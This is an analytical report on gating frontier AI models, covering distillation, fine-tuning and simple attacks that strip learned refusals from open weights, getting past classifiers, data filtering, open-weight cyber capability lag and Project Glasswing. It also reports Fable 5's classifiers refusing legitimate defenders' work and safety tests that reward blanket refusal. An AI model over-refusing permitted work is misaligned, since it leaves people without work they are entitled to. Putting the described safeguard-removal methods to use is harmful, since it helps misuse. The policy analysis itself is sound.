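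Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from academic research into ordinary industrial use. In one 2024 experiment, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples. Banning an account stops new data collection, but the customer can still train models on the examples they have already saved.

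People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The second view seems more plausible, since a student model needs a capable base model and a lot of computing before it can make good use of a teacher's answers. To measure the effect, researchers would need to train the same base model with and without data from American models, and neither side has published such a comparison.

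Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American companies have also built products on Chinese open-weight models. But the Chinese developers chose to publish those weights, whereas Anthropic doesn't allow companies in China to use Claude.

The White House planned to share information about campaigns with American companies and help them coordinate their response, according to ASIS International's coverage of an April memo. Lawfare doubted that the plan would worry Chinese developers. In the September advisory, the agencies recommended that companies compare activity across AI providers and cloud platforms, and watch for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage. They also suggested subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. That could work, but honest customers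 who were wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing why. The agencies also say that distillers already have systems to check the quality of the answers they collect.

### Does a copy keep the dangerous abilities and the safeguards?

A student model doesn't come with the teacher's account checks, classifiers or logs, because these are separate from the answers it learns from. The student could learn to refuse harmful requests if its training data included the teacher's refusals, but its developer can easily delete them from the data. Anthropic says that distilled models are "unlikely to retain" its safeguards. In the April memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that distillation also lets companies deliberately strip out security protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

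This is a reasonable prediction, but Anthropic provides no safety tests of the distilled models. The developer of a student model can also add its own restrictions. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude to write acceptable replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics. DeepSeek could train a model to refuse requests for help with weapons in much the same way. But if it published the weights, users could train the refusals out.

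Whether dangerous abilities carry over to a distilled model depends on what the distiller could collect. Kratsios acknowledged that distilled models don't match the originals' full capabilities. The campaigns Anthropic described focused on coding and tool use, which are useful for both ordinary programming and hacking. A student model that got better at finding and fixing software flaws would probably also get better at exploiting them.

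The classifiers on a hosted model can limit what a distiller learns about the most dangerous subjects. At launch, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered the cybersecurity requests that Fable 5 blocked. A company distilling Fable 5 would therefore have collected the weaker model's answers to those requests, unless it used a jailbreak. It could still have copied Fable 5's general reasoning and coding skills, then used other data to train the student model on hacking or biology. None of the public accusations of distillation includes a test of how much a student model's dangerous abilities improved.

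Someone with special access could collect more dangerous material, because the model they use has fewer blocks. Anthropic says that security research programmes were among the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts, and it has since tightened its checks on them. If an organisation with Red Team Access filled its 75 places and each user sent 670 requests in a month, it would collect about 50,000 answers, nearly ten times as many as the Shanghai researchers selected from o1. Requests at that rate could look like normal work for a security team, though nobody has shown that 50,000 answers would be enough to teach a weaker model advanced hacking.

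## How do gates compare with usage policies and safeguards inside the model?

A gate stops protecting a model once someone else has a copy of the weights. The law still applies to that person, and the copy keeps whatever restrictions the developer trained into it. Rules and trained-in restrictions also work alongside the gate on hosted models, so developers have to decide how much to rely on each.

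### What a rule can do without a gate

People who agree with a rule may follow it even if nobody enforces it. For everyone else, the deterrent is roughly:

chance that someone identifies them × chance that a court or company can reach them × size of the penalty

A large penalty for violating a usage policy does little to deter misuse if the chance of identifying the violator or of enforcing the penalty is close to zero. A software company with offices and customers is easy to identify and sue. Someone who downloads a model anonymously is hard to identify, and a penalty is hard to enforce against a foreign army.

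Meta had trouble enforcing its usage policy for Llama. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, reported that six Chinese researchers had fine-tuned Llama 2 13B to make ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Chinese army's leading research body. Meta's terms prohibited military use, espionage and weapons development. The researchers were easy to identify because they had described their work in a paper under their own names, and Meta called the use unauthorised. But they already had the weights, so Meta could not cut off their access by closing an account. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, also described enforcing Llama's ban on military use as a challenge.

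The case is better evidence of a broken rule than of harm. The researchers used only 100,000 military dialogues, and Joelle Pineau, a vice president at Meta, doubted that so little data had added much. Reuters couldn't confirm what ChatBIT could do, and the researchers didn't say whether anyone was using it in service. They also published their work in a paper, which people with more to hide wouldn't have done.

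Many open-weight models have licences that restrict how people use them, for example by forbidding harassment or malware. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. About 650,000 had a licence. Of those, 12.1% had a licence that restricted use in this way, and 61.5% had an ordinary open-source licence. Software that scans a project's code can often identify which model the project uses, but it is much worse at identifying what the owner uses the model for. The paper describes tools for tracking whether people obey these licences as "severely lacking".

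Researchers have therefore mostly measured whether the restrictions stay attached as people reuse a model, which is easier. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced popular models into about 136,000 software projects. AI-specific licences commonly require an application to include the original terms. In 35.5% of the links between a model and a project, the project's licence conflicted with the model's, usually because the developer had replaced the restrictions with a permissive licence. Only 0.4% of projects that used a model with an AI-specific licence kept that type of licence. But the conflict rate depends heavily on the rules for what counts as a conflict. Under two older sets of rules, it was only 1.1% and 3.2%.

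*AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a newer study of 908,449 models on Hugging Face, reports that 55.46% had a compliance risk or licence information that was missing or contradictory. When people fine-tuned one model to make another, the licence drifted from the original terms in 8.05% of cases. These figures come from software that flags possible problems and doesn't make legal findings. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models, also found drift towards looser terms. Google's licence for its Gemma models requires anyone who passes on a model to include a copy of the agreement.

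None of these studies measures how often people use open models for forbidden purposes. A developer who puts the wrong licence on a harmless translation app breaks the terms without hurting anyone. Dropping the original terms still matters, because the next user may never learn that the restrictions exist.

Rules are easier to enforce on websites that host models than on the people who download them. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) reports 11,598 "uncensored" models, which people had built or altered to refuse less, among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face. They averaged 15,461 downloads each, but Hugging Face had flagged only 16.52% of them under its content policy, with a label saying the model wasn't for all audiences.

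*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) cites an earlier survey of 8,608 such models, which complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. The most active 5% of producers had made 60% of the models. Hugging Face could therefore remove a large share by acting against relatively few accounts. That would make the models harder for casual users to find, but people who had already downloaded them would keep their copies and could upload them again.

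A law can apply before release, while a single known company still has the only copy. One option NTIA listed for the US government was requiring agency approval of a model's licence before the developer releases the weights. This would give the government someone to hold responsible, but it would miss some serious misuse. NTIA points out that people make sexual images of children with models well below 10 billion parameters, the size at which its category of powerful "dual-use" models begins. Some commenters on NTIA's work also argued that the US Constitution protects publishing weights as free speech, which others dispute.

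### Learned refusals

Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests after it has acquired most of its knowledge. They collect examples of these requests and train the model to prefer a refusal over an answer. This changes how the model responds but leaves most of that knowledge in place. Most users of a hosted model can only change what they type, but someone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

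According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, dozens of fine-tuning steps are enough to undo even the best ordinary safety training. A step is one small update to the weights, and training a model from scratch takes many thousands. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), 73 runs of an automated search to remove refusals took 32.7 hours in total on single graphics processors, an average of about 27 minutes each.

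In the broadest test, *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models, including five that other researchers had hardened, in nine ways. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge, because a model that loses its general abilities is less useful for misuse. They could make every model score above 0.74. Larger models were no safer in a smaller set of tests, in which a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.93 after fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples.

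The score shows that refusals give open weights almost no lasting protection, though it doesn't measure whether the instructions would work in practice. Refusals still protect against people who ask once and give up, and against companies' customers who can't alter the model.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Some developers have tried to make refusals harder to remove. TAR simulates a fine-tuning attack during training, checks how harmful the model has become, and adjusts the original weights so that the refusals survive. SEAM tries to make fine-tuning for harmful answers also damage the model's useful abilities. It compares the gradient for improving harmful answers with the gradient for improving ordinary ones, and trains the model to make their cosine similarity as low as possible. The minimum is −1, when the two gradients point in opposite directions.

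In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tried two simple attacks that don't involve fine-tuning. The protected models mostly answered fewer than 10% of harmful requests before the attacks, and between 16% and 96% afterwards, depending on the model, the defence and the test. One attack had up to 96 settings, and the researchers counted a success if any of them worked, but ten well-chosen settings produced most of the effect. Both defences focused on fine-tuning and left the harmful knowledge in the weights, where other methods could reach it.

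These defences also make the model worse for honest users. On a general knowledge test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 68.0% without them, 63.0% with SEAM and 47.4% with TAR. Kuo and colleagues' own defence cut the success of their main attack on a small Gemma model from 93% to 49%, but the model then refused 11% of harmless requests, up from none.

Hossain and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after testing seven defences on three models. Four defences barely changed the average harm score on two of the models. Two others reduced the Llama models' general knowledge scores from around 40% to below 10% but still did not stop them from giving harmful answers.

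Some defences did better against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful examples. After the researchers adjusted its settings, a defence called Booster reduced one model's harm score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07, although it helped another model much less. Such defences could help a provider that lets customers fine-tune a hosted model, because the provider can limit training and screen the examples. Someone training a model on their own hardware can use as many steps and as much harmful data as they like.

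### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also try to stop a model from learning dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. The models had the same design, but the researchers filtered the training text for some of them to remove biology related to weapons.

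The filter worked in two stages:

- **Keywords.** The researchers used a language model to collect key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. A training document with fewer than two of these terms passed immediately, as about 92% of documents did in the main part of training.
- **A classifier.** A small model read the remaining documents and removed those it judged to be about the dangerous subject. This used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the main model.

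In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the keywords caught, about 8% to 9% of the total. Many were harmless.

The researchers tested the models on public biology questions that stand in for weapons knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer got 46% of the original multiple-choice questions right, so they removed questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. They also tested the models without showing them the choices together, and the filtered models did about as well as guessing. They found no loss of ability outside biology.

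They then attacked the models by training them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as many as earlier defences had withstood. Training the models on unrelated encyclopedia articles didn't restore the knowledge, though it quickly weakened a defence the researchers had added after training.

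This is much better evidence of durable protection than any test of refusals has produced. But the attack took only 17 hours on two powerful processors, so an attacker could train for longer. The remaining protection would then depend on whether the attacker could find suitable text, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says it is unclear how much of an obstacle that is. It is also unclear whether larger models, which can learn more from each example, would need stricter filtering.

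A model without dangerous knowledge can still use a document that contains it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well on biology questions that they otherwise couldn't answer. An extra defence called circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, prevented this. But no model resisted when the attacker both fine-tuned it and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues argue that someone who can find the right paper doesn't get much more help from a model. That is probably true for a biologist, but a novice may need the model to explain the paper, which a filtered model could do.

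Filtering also doesn't suit every danger. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* concludes that it works best for whole fields of science, and less well for narrow topics or for general traits such as toxicity. An attempt to filter the training data for gpt-oss was ineffective, which suggests that the details of the method matter. Cybersecurity is harder still, because a model that knows nothing about breaking into systems would be bad at defending them. Even in biology, removing a model's knowledge of virology to keep it from helping terrorists also keeps it from helping virologists.

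### Who each layer stops

The table compares how the three layers affect five kinds of people. "Access" includes the classifiers and monitoring that depend on hosting. "Slows" can mean a delay of anywhere from a few minutes to months.

| | Policy | Access | Safeguards in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Casual misuser of a hosted model** | Slows. Some people obey the terms or fear losing their account. | Stops most. Classifiers block obvious requests. | Stops most. The model refuses obvious requests, and the user doesn't persist. |
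| **Skilled jailbreaker with an account** | Slows, if the provider knows who they are and the law can reach them. | Slows. Getting past classifiers takes many attempts, which can lead to a ban. | Slows. Jailbreaks can defeat refusals but can't extract knowledge the model never learned. |
| **Holder of stolen credentials** | Does not affect most. The records identify the victim. | Slows. The login works, but classifiers still apply and the provider can cancel it. | Slows. The model still refuses, though less often if the victim had special access. |
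| **Thief of the weights** | Does not affect most. The theft is already a crime, and the thief may work for a foreign state. | Does not affect once the weights have left the server. Until then, security can stop or slow the theft. | Slows. Refusals come off quickly. Restoring filtered knowledge takes more work. |
| **User of an open-weight model** | Slows companies that fear a lawsuit. Does not affect anonymous users. | Does not affect. The user needs no account or server. | Slows, for the same reasons as with stolen weights. |

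Safeguards in the weights are the only layer with some technical effect in all five rows, but they are easiest to defeat in the last two, where nothing else is likely to stop a determined person. Access controls do the most against people who use a hosted model, but they don't restrict people who run their own.

### Relying on gates alone

A developer could reasonably rely on a gate in place of safeguards in the weights if everyone who used the model came through the gate, the gate gave each user the right level of access, and its classifiers caught everything that learned refusals would.

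Nearly everyone who uses a hosted model goes through the gate. If someone stole the weights, refusals would add little protection, because anyone skilled enough to steal the weights could probably remove the refusals within hours. Filtering would add more, because the thief would have to restore the missing knowledge.

Gates aren't a reliable way to decide who should get what access. Vetting lets in some people who will misuse the model, and employees can share their logins. A model that declines the worst requests limits the damage when that happens.

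How much refusals add to classifiers depends on the provider's settings. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers blocked most of the jailbreaks that the model alone let through. In OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme, by contrast, approved defenders no longer face the separate cybersecurity filters, but learned refusals still stop GPT-5.6 Sol from completing most advanced hacking requests. Without those refusals, OpenAI would have had to leave the filters on or give Blue members much more help with attacks.

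Safeguards in the weights are therefore still necessary even with gates. But if a hosted model already has strong classifiers, better refusals may add only a little protection for ordinary accounts.

### Relying on the weights alone

If a developer could build safeguards that nobody could remove, it might publish the model's weights and do without accounts, vetting and monitoring. This would work only if the developer could separate harmful abilities from useful ones, or if everyone went without both.

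No existing safeguard is that robust, though filtering for biology comes closest. Defenders and attackers also share some requests, and even a perfect safeguard could not distinguish them by the request alone. If a security tester and a criminal send a model exactly the same words, it can only help both, refuse both or choose at random.

For example, suppose 980 testers and 20 criminals ask for the same attack code. These figures are invented. The gate in the table rejects 5% of legitimate users and 90% of malicious ones, as in the earlier vetting example.

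| | Testers refused | Criminals refused |
|---|---|---|
| Model helps everyone | 0 | 0 |
| Model refuses half of requests at random | 490 | 10 |
| Model refuses everyone | 980 | 20 |
| Gate checks credentials | 49 | 18 |

The model turns away 49 testers for every criminal, no matter how often it refuses. The gate turns away fewer than three per criminal because it uses information that isn't in the request.

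Users could describe their job in the request, but the spies who used Claude in 2025 also said they worked for security companies. The model could ask for proof, such as a signed contract with the system's owner, but checking that the contract is genuine and belongs to the user is what a gate does. Keyed weights move the check onto the user's machine, but they still depend on a credential.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues reach a similar view in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), their plan for Google DeepMind. They write that removing a dangerous capability entirely would be ideal, but it remains technically difficult and may damage too many beneficial uses. Their plan therefore adds monitoring and limits the most dangerous capabilities to vetted users and approved purposes.

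The case for relying on safeguards in the weights is stronger when hardly anyone has a good reason to want the ability. If an image generator couldn't make sexual pictures of children, and nobody could train it to, the developer wouldn't need to vet users to prevent that misuse. Better safeguards in the weights could therefore reduce the number of abilities that need a gate. They would help least in cybersecurity, where many legitimate users need the same abilities as attackers.

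### Where one layer depends on another

Chinese organisations have broken both Meta's and Anthropic's rules. Meta could only object to ChatBIT, but Anthropic could close the accounts of companies it caught distilling Claude. Hosting a model also gives the provider records of who broke a rule and how, which it can pass to the police or use in court.

Gated access also requires usage terms. When Anthropic approves a security firm, it relies on these terms to define which targets are allowed and to forbid the firm from reselling access. Without them, Anthropic would have much less basis for removing a firm that gives its own customers access.

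Safeguards in a model's weights still work when someone gets past the login. A thief who steals an ordinary user's API key gets a model that refuses to write ransomware, even if the provider hasn't noticed the theft. This protection is weakest on the accounts most useful to criminals. Someone who stole access to one of OpenAI's specialised Cyber models would get few refusals, so OpenAI has to rely more on hardware keys, registered network addresses and monitoring. A provider that gives vetted users a more permissive model is replacing one safeguard with another, so it should make those users' logins correspondingly harder to steal.

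Filtering and gates can work together without that trade-off. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could filter dangerous biology out of a hosted model's training data, then keep the knowledge in a separate database that the model can consult only for trusted users. A vetted virologist would get answers based on the database. Someone who jailbroke the model from an ordinary account would not, and neither would a thief who took the weights but not the database. However, the virologist might get worse help than from a model that had learned the subject. Human experts find and use information better than novices do, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that nobody appears to have tested directly whether the same is true of large models.

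## How long does a gate keep a capability scarce?

Someone who can't get through a gate can look for another model. Suppose a criminal wants working attack code for a flaw in a hospital's software, and Anthropic's gate on its Mythos models never fails. If an open-weight model can write the same code, the criminal can download that model or rent it from a company that hosts it, and the gate makes no difference to the attack.

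For any one capability, a gate is useful for the shorter of two periods:

- the time until people get through the gate
- the time until someone releases an ungated model that can do the same thing

If an ungated model with the same capability will arrive in six months, strengthening the gate to last ten years instead of one won't keep that capability scarce any longer. The gate still matters for capabilities the ungated model lacks, and developers keep adding more of these by training better models.

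Price is unlikely to deter criminals. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got around this by asking again.

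### How far behind are open-weight models?

In the newest measurement, the general lag of open-weight models behind closed models was about three months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index that scores models from different years on a common scale. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. It had been 93 days since a closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, first performed that well. Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368.

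When Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, the model was only 64 days behind closed models. That lag has grown by a day every day since, and will keep growing until someone releases a better open-weight model. The 64-day figure is the better guide to scarcity because it measures how long that level of performance was available only from closed models. Other leading open-weight models were 71 to 175 days behind at release.

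Raschka compared open-weight models only with closed models that the public could use, and noted that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Open-weight models could therefore take longer to catch up with a gated model.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that open-weight models lagged behind the leading closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. Epoch AI used a generous standard, counting the open-weight model as having caught up if that model came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When it required the open-weight model to have the higher score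 in the main estimate, the lag rose to six months.

Even six months may be an underestimate. Open-weight models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively for public tests.

### Does the lag hold for hacking and biology?

A model can be close to the leading models in general capability but much further behind at hacking. On Raschka's index, Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release. In July, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested its hacking skills. CAISI (2026) reported that the best American models wrote code that could hijack the target program in an average of 20 out of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 out of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American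 models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders.

Several studies have measured the hacking lag directly. UK AISI's July study used 70 short tasks and a smaller set of simulated attacks. Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) used a version of Epoch AI's index based on cybersecurity tests. In December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results from three new simulated networks with stronger defences.

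| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks, July | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Simulated attacks, July | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Cybersecurity index, October | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| Simulated attacks, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months |

The October figure appears to be measured back from October, several weeks after GLM-5.3's weights were released, so the lag at release was probably shorter. UK AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The lag therefore shortened, perhaps partly because of distillation, and UK AISI concluded in December that it had "broadly held" since then.

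The lag also depends on which hacking skill is tested. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, but trailed both on ExploitBench, a test of turning flaws into working attacks. In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

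Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the lag in dangerous biology, and UK AISI warns against applying its cybersecurity results to other subjects. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked comparatively few sensitive biology questions, which is evidence of weak safeguards but doesn't show how much the model knows. The biology lag could be short because developers can train on published papers, or long if they filter those papers out, since filtering has worked better for biology than it probably would for hacking.

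### Project Glasswing and the head start

A gate that lasts only a few months can still be useful if defenders use that time to find and fix flaws. Finding a flaw no longer helps an attacker once every user has installed the fix, so it matters whether defenders or attackers first get a model that is good at finding flaws.

Anthropic designed Project Glasswing to give defenders that head start. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), roughly 50 organisations got access to Mythos Preview in April (Axios had reported about 40) and used it to scan their own code. In June, Anthropic added about 150 more, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. In October, it let any security team apply for access to its Mythos models.

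Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. At least one open-weight model, GLM-5.3, came close sooner. Anthropic's September analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, but Epoch AI's scores also put the two models fairly close together. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives GLM-5.3 160 on the cybersecurity index and Mythos Preview 165, but cautions that some scores rest on only a few tests.

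Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, then published them under the permissive MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks is long enough to fix an urgent flaw but too short to fix thousands.

### How many flaws did defenders fix?

By early June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical. Mythos Preview also found 271 flaws in the Firefox browser. Anthropic wrote that the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and fixing flaws.

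The available figures for open-source software show how severe that bottleneck was. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in June that open-source maintainers had fixed 97 of the 1,596 flaws reported to them, or about 6%. Anthropic had earlier counted 75 fixes for 530 reports of the most serious flaws. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes.

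These counts don't include fixes that Glasswing's partners made to their own code, and some of the reports were probably only weeks old. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a later total, so outsiders can't tell how much of the work defenders finished before GLM-5.3 arrived.

A gate can give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers get a comparable model. Suppose defenders know of 10,000 flaws when a gated model appears, and have fixed 70% of them by the time an open-weight model catches up six months later. That leaves 3,000 flaws exposed. Without the gate, attackers would have had the model on the first day, when all 10,000 were exposed.

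To fix 70% of the flaws in six months at a steady rate, defenders would have to fix about 18% of those remaining each month. The table shows the share still exposed if they work faster or the open-weight model arrives at a different time.

| Share of remaining flaws fixed each month | Open-weight model arrives after 4 months | After 6 months | After 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 45% exposed | 30% exposed | 25% exposed |
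| 33% | 20% exposed | 9% exposed | 6% exposed |

The provider has little control over the six months, which depend on when another developer publishes its weights, though it might gain some time by making distillation harder. It has more influence over the 70%, because it decides which defenders get the model and how soon. If it admits more defenders, they can fix more flaws, but more people might misuse the model or share a login. Defenders also need staff to write and test the fixes, and the model can do only part of that work.

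For open-source software, 70% looks optimistic. Maintainers had fixed 6% of the flaws about two months after Glasswing began. If they fixed 6% of the remaining flaws every two months, they would have fixed about 17% after six months. The true pace may have been faster, since they learned of many flaws partway through those first two months.

A finished fix doesn't protect users until they install it. Firefox's developers publish some fixes in the browser's source code before users receive the update. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. In one case, visiting a web page was enough to let the attacker steal files from the user's computer. Publishing a fix can therefore increase the danger for a while. Defenders benefit fully from a head start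 only if they deliver the updates before it ends.

### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a model is the danger it adds to what people can already do with other models and tools. For a gated model, the comparison is:

marginal risk of removing the gate = expected harm without the gate − expected harm with the gate

A gate prevents less harm when criminals can use other capable models instead, even if the gated model is as dangerous as before. Suppose criminals would carry out 100 serious attacks a month if anyone could use Mythos Preview, and 20 if it stayed gated and they had only weaker models. The gate would prevent 80 attacks a month. If an open-weight model then let criminals carry out 90 attacks a month without Mythos Preview, the gate would prevent only 10.

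These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to GLM-5.3. Its release weakened the case for strict limits on Mythos Preview's hacking capabilities, but the case for limiting newer models is stronger. In October, the leading closed models scored 171 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, 11 points above GLM-5.3. The right comparison is with models that criminals can use, because a capability isn't safe to give to everyone just because vetted security teams have it.

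It is not clear how much harm the gate on Mythos Preview prevented, even before GLM-5.3 arrived. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his argument from earlier that autumn. He had claimed that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights in April. He expected cyberattacks to increase, but as an acceleration of an existing trend. His main evidence was that GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month with little sign of major change. A wave of disclosures of critical flaws followed, which people called "Black October". Lambert largely stood by his argument, but was nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word.

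The quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release are weak evidence about what would have happened in April. By the time of the release, Glasswing's partners had been looking for flaws for months, and that head start may be part of the reason little happened. Victims may also take more than a month to discover an attack. The October disclosures are also hard to interpret, because defenders may have found the flaws before any attacker used them.

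If each developer assesses marginal risk by comparing its model only with the last one released, every step may seem minor while the total risk keeps rising. A developer considering an open release should therefore also ask how much risk the available models now pose together, and whether defenders are keeping up.

### When is a short delay worth having?

A short delay is valuable while defenders are still making progress. In the example above, if the open-weight model arrives after seven months instead of six, defenders working at the original pace fix about 500 more flaws. But some flaws will remain however long the gate lasts, such as those in old medical equipment that the manufacturer no longer updates, and an attacker may need only one of them.

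Biological defences are much harder to improve in a few months than software, where a company can write one fix and send it to millions of computers. A new vaccine has to be developed, tested and manufactured, and then given to people one by one. Defenders may not even know which disease to prepare for. After a six-month delay, the public could be almost as vulnerable as before.

The six-month delay would still help, because fewer people could attempt an attack during that time and companies that make DNA to order would have some time to improve their checks on customers. But most of the danger would remain when an ungated model arrived. A gate on dangerous biology therefore needs to last much longer than a gate on finding software flaws. It can last that long only if every developer of a capable model keeps a similar gate or leaves the dangerous knowledge out of the model.

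## What do gates cost, and whom do they shut out?

Honest people who can't get through a gate go without the capability for as long as the gate lasts. This delay matters for security workers because attackers are getting better tools too. In its August 2026 open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, OpenAI warned of a "limited window" for strengthening defences.

### Defenders who get refused

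Security workers began complaining about Fable 5's classifiers within days of its launch in June 2026. *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic* (Сизов, 2026) relays a TechCrunch story in which Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force team said the model refused even to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, a security veteran, said that asking for secure code was enough to move a user to the weaker fallback model. An Anthropic product manager told Axios in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate work might be affected.

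Most safety tests miss the problem because they count every refusal as a success, according to *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), so a model that refused every defender would score very well. The study instead used data from a real cyber defence competition. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the same filter can also block a harmless request and pass a malicious one that the user has disguised. It proposes judging a request by how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how much harm could follow, how much defenders would benefit, how often legitimate users make such requests, and how technically complex the task is. This could prevent refusals like the one over the blog post, but it can't distinguish a tester from a criminal who asks for the same attack code.

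Defenders can apply for access, which is the best reply to their complaint. A researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) described being blocked by Claude in the morning and approved by Anthropic the same afternoon. But that was one early applicant, and heavy demand has since slowed reviews for the higher tiers. Applying also works best for people with paperwork. A volunteer who maintains an important piece of open-source software may have no company, no certificates and no accepted ID, or may live in a country where the provider doesn't sell. For such people, a lowest tier with quick approval and few requirements matters more than anything the higher tiers offer.

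### Companies that choose who gets ahead

Security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure. By June 2026 they also competed for access to models, and organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic to let them use Mythos Preview, Axios reported. A firm with access may find flaws that an equally trustworthy rival can't, and win the rival's customers. Anthropic sells its own scanning tool, Claude Security, so some of the firms applying for access are its potential competitors.

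There is a stronger case for restricting who can use a hacking model than for letting one company decide who qualifies. Access has to be selective because defenders need the model and criminals would use it too if it were open to everyone. The developer knows the model best and can react within hours, which is some reason to let it choose. Published criteria help, but a rejected applicant who wants a second review has to ask the same company.

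A government could set the rules instead, as Shevlane suggested when he first described structured access. In June 2026 the US government took control of two companies' lists.

### The export-control order of June 2026

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for developers to show new models to the government before release. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government about the launch several times without hearing an objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

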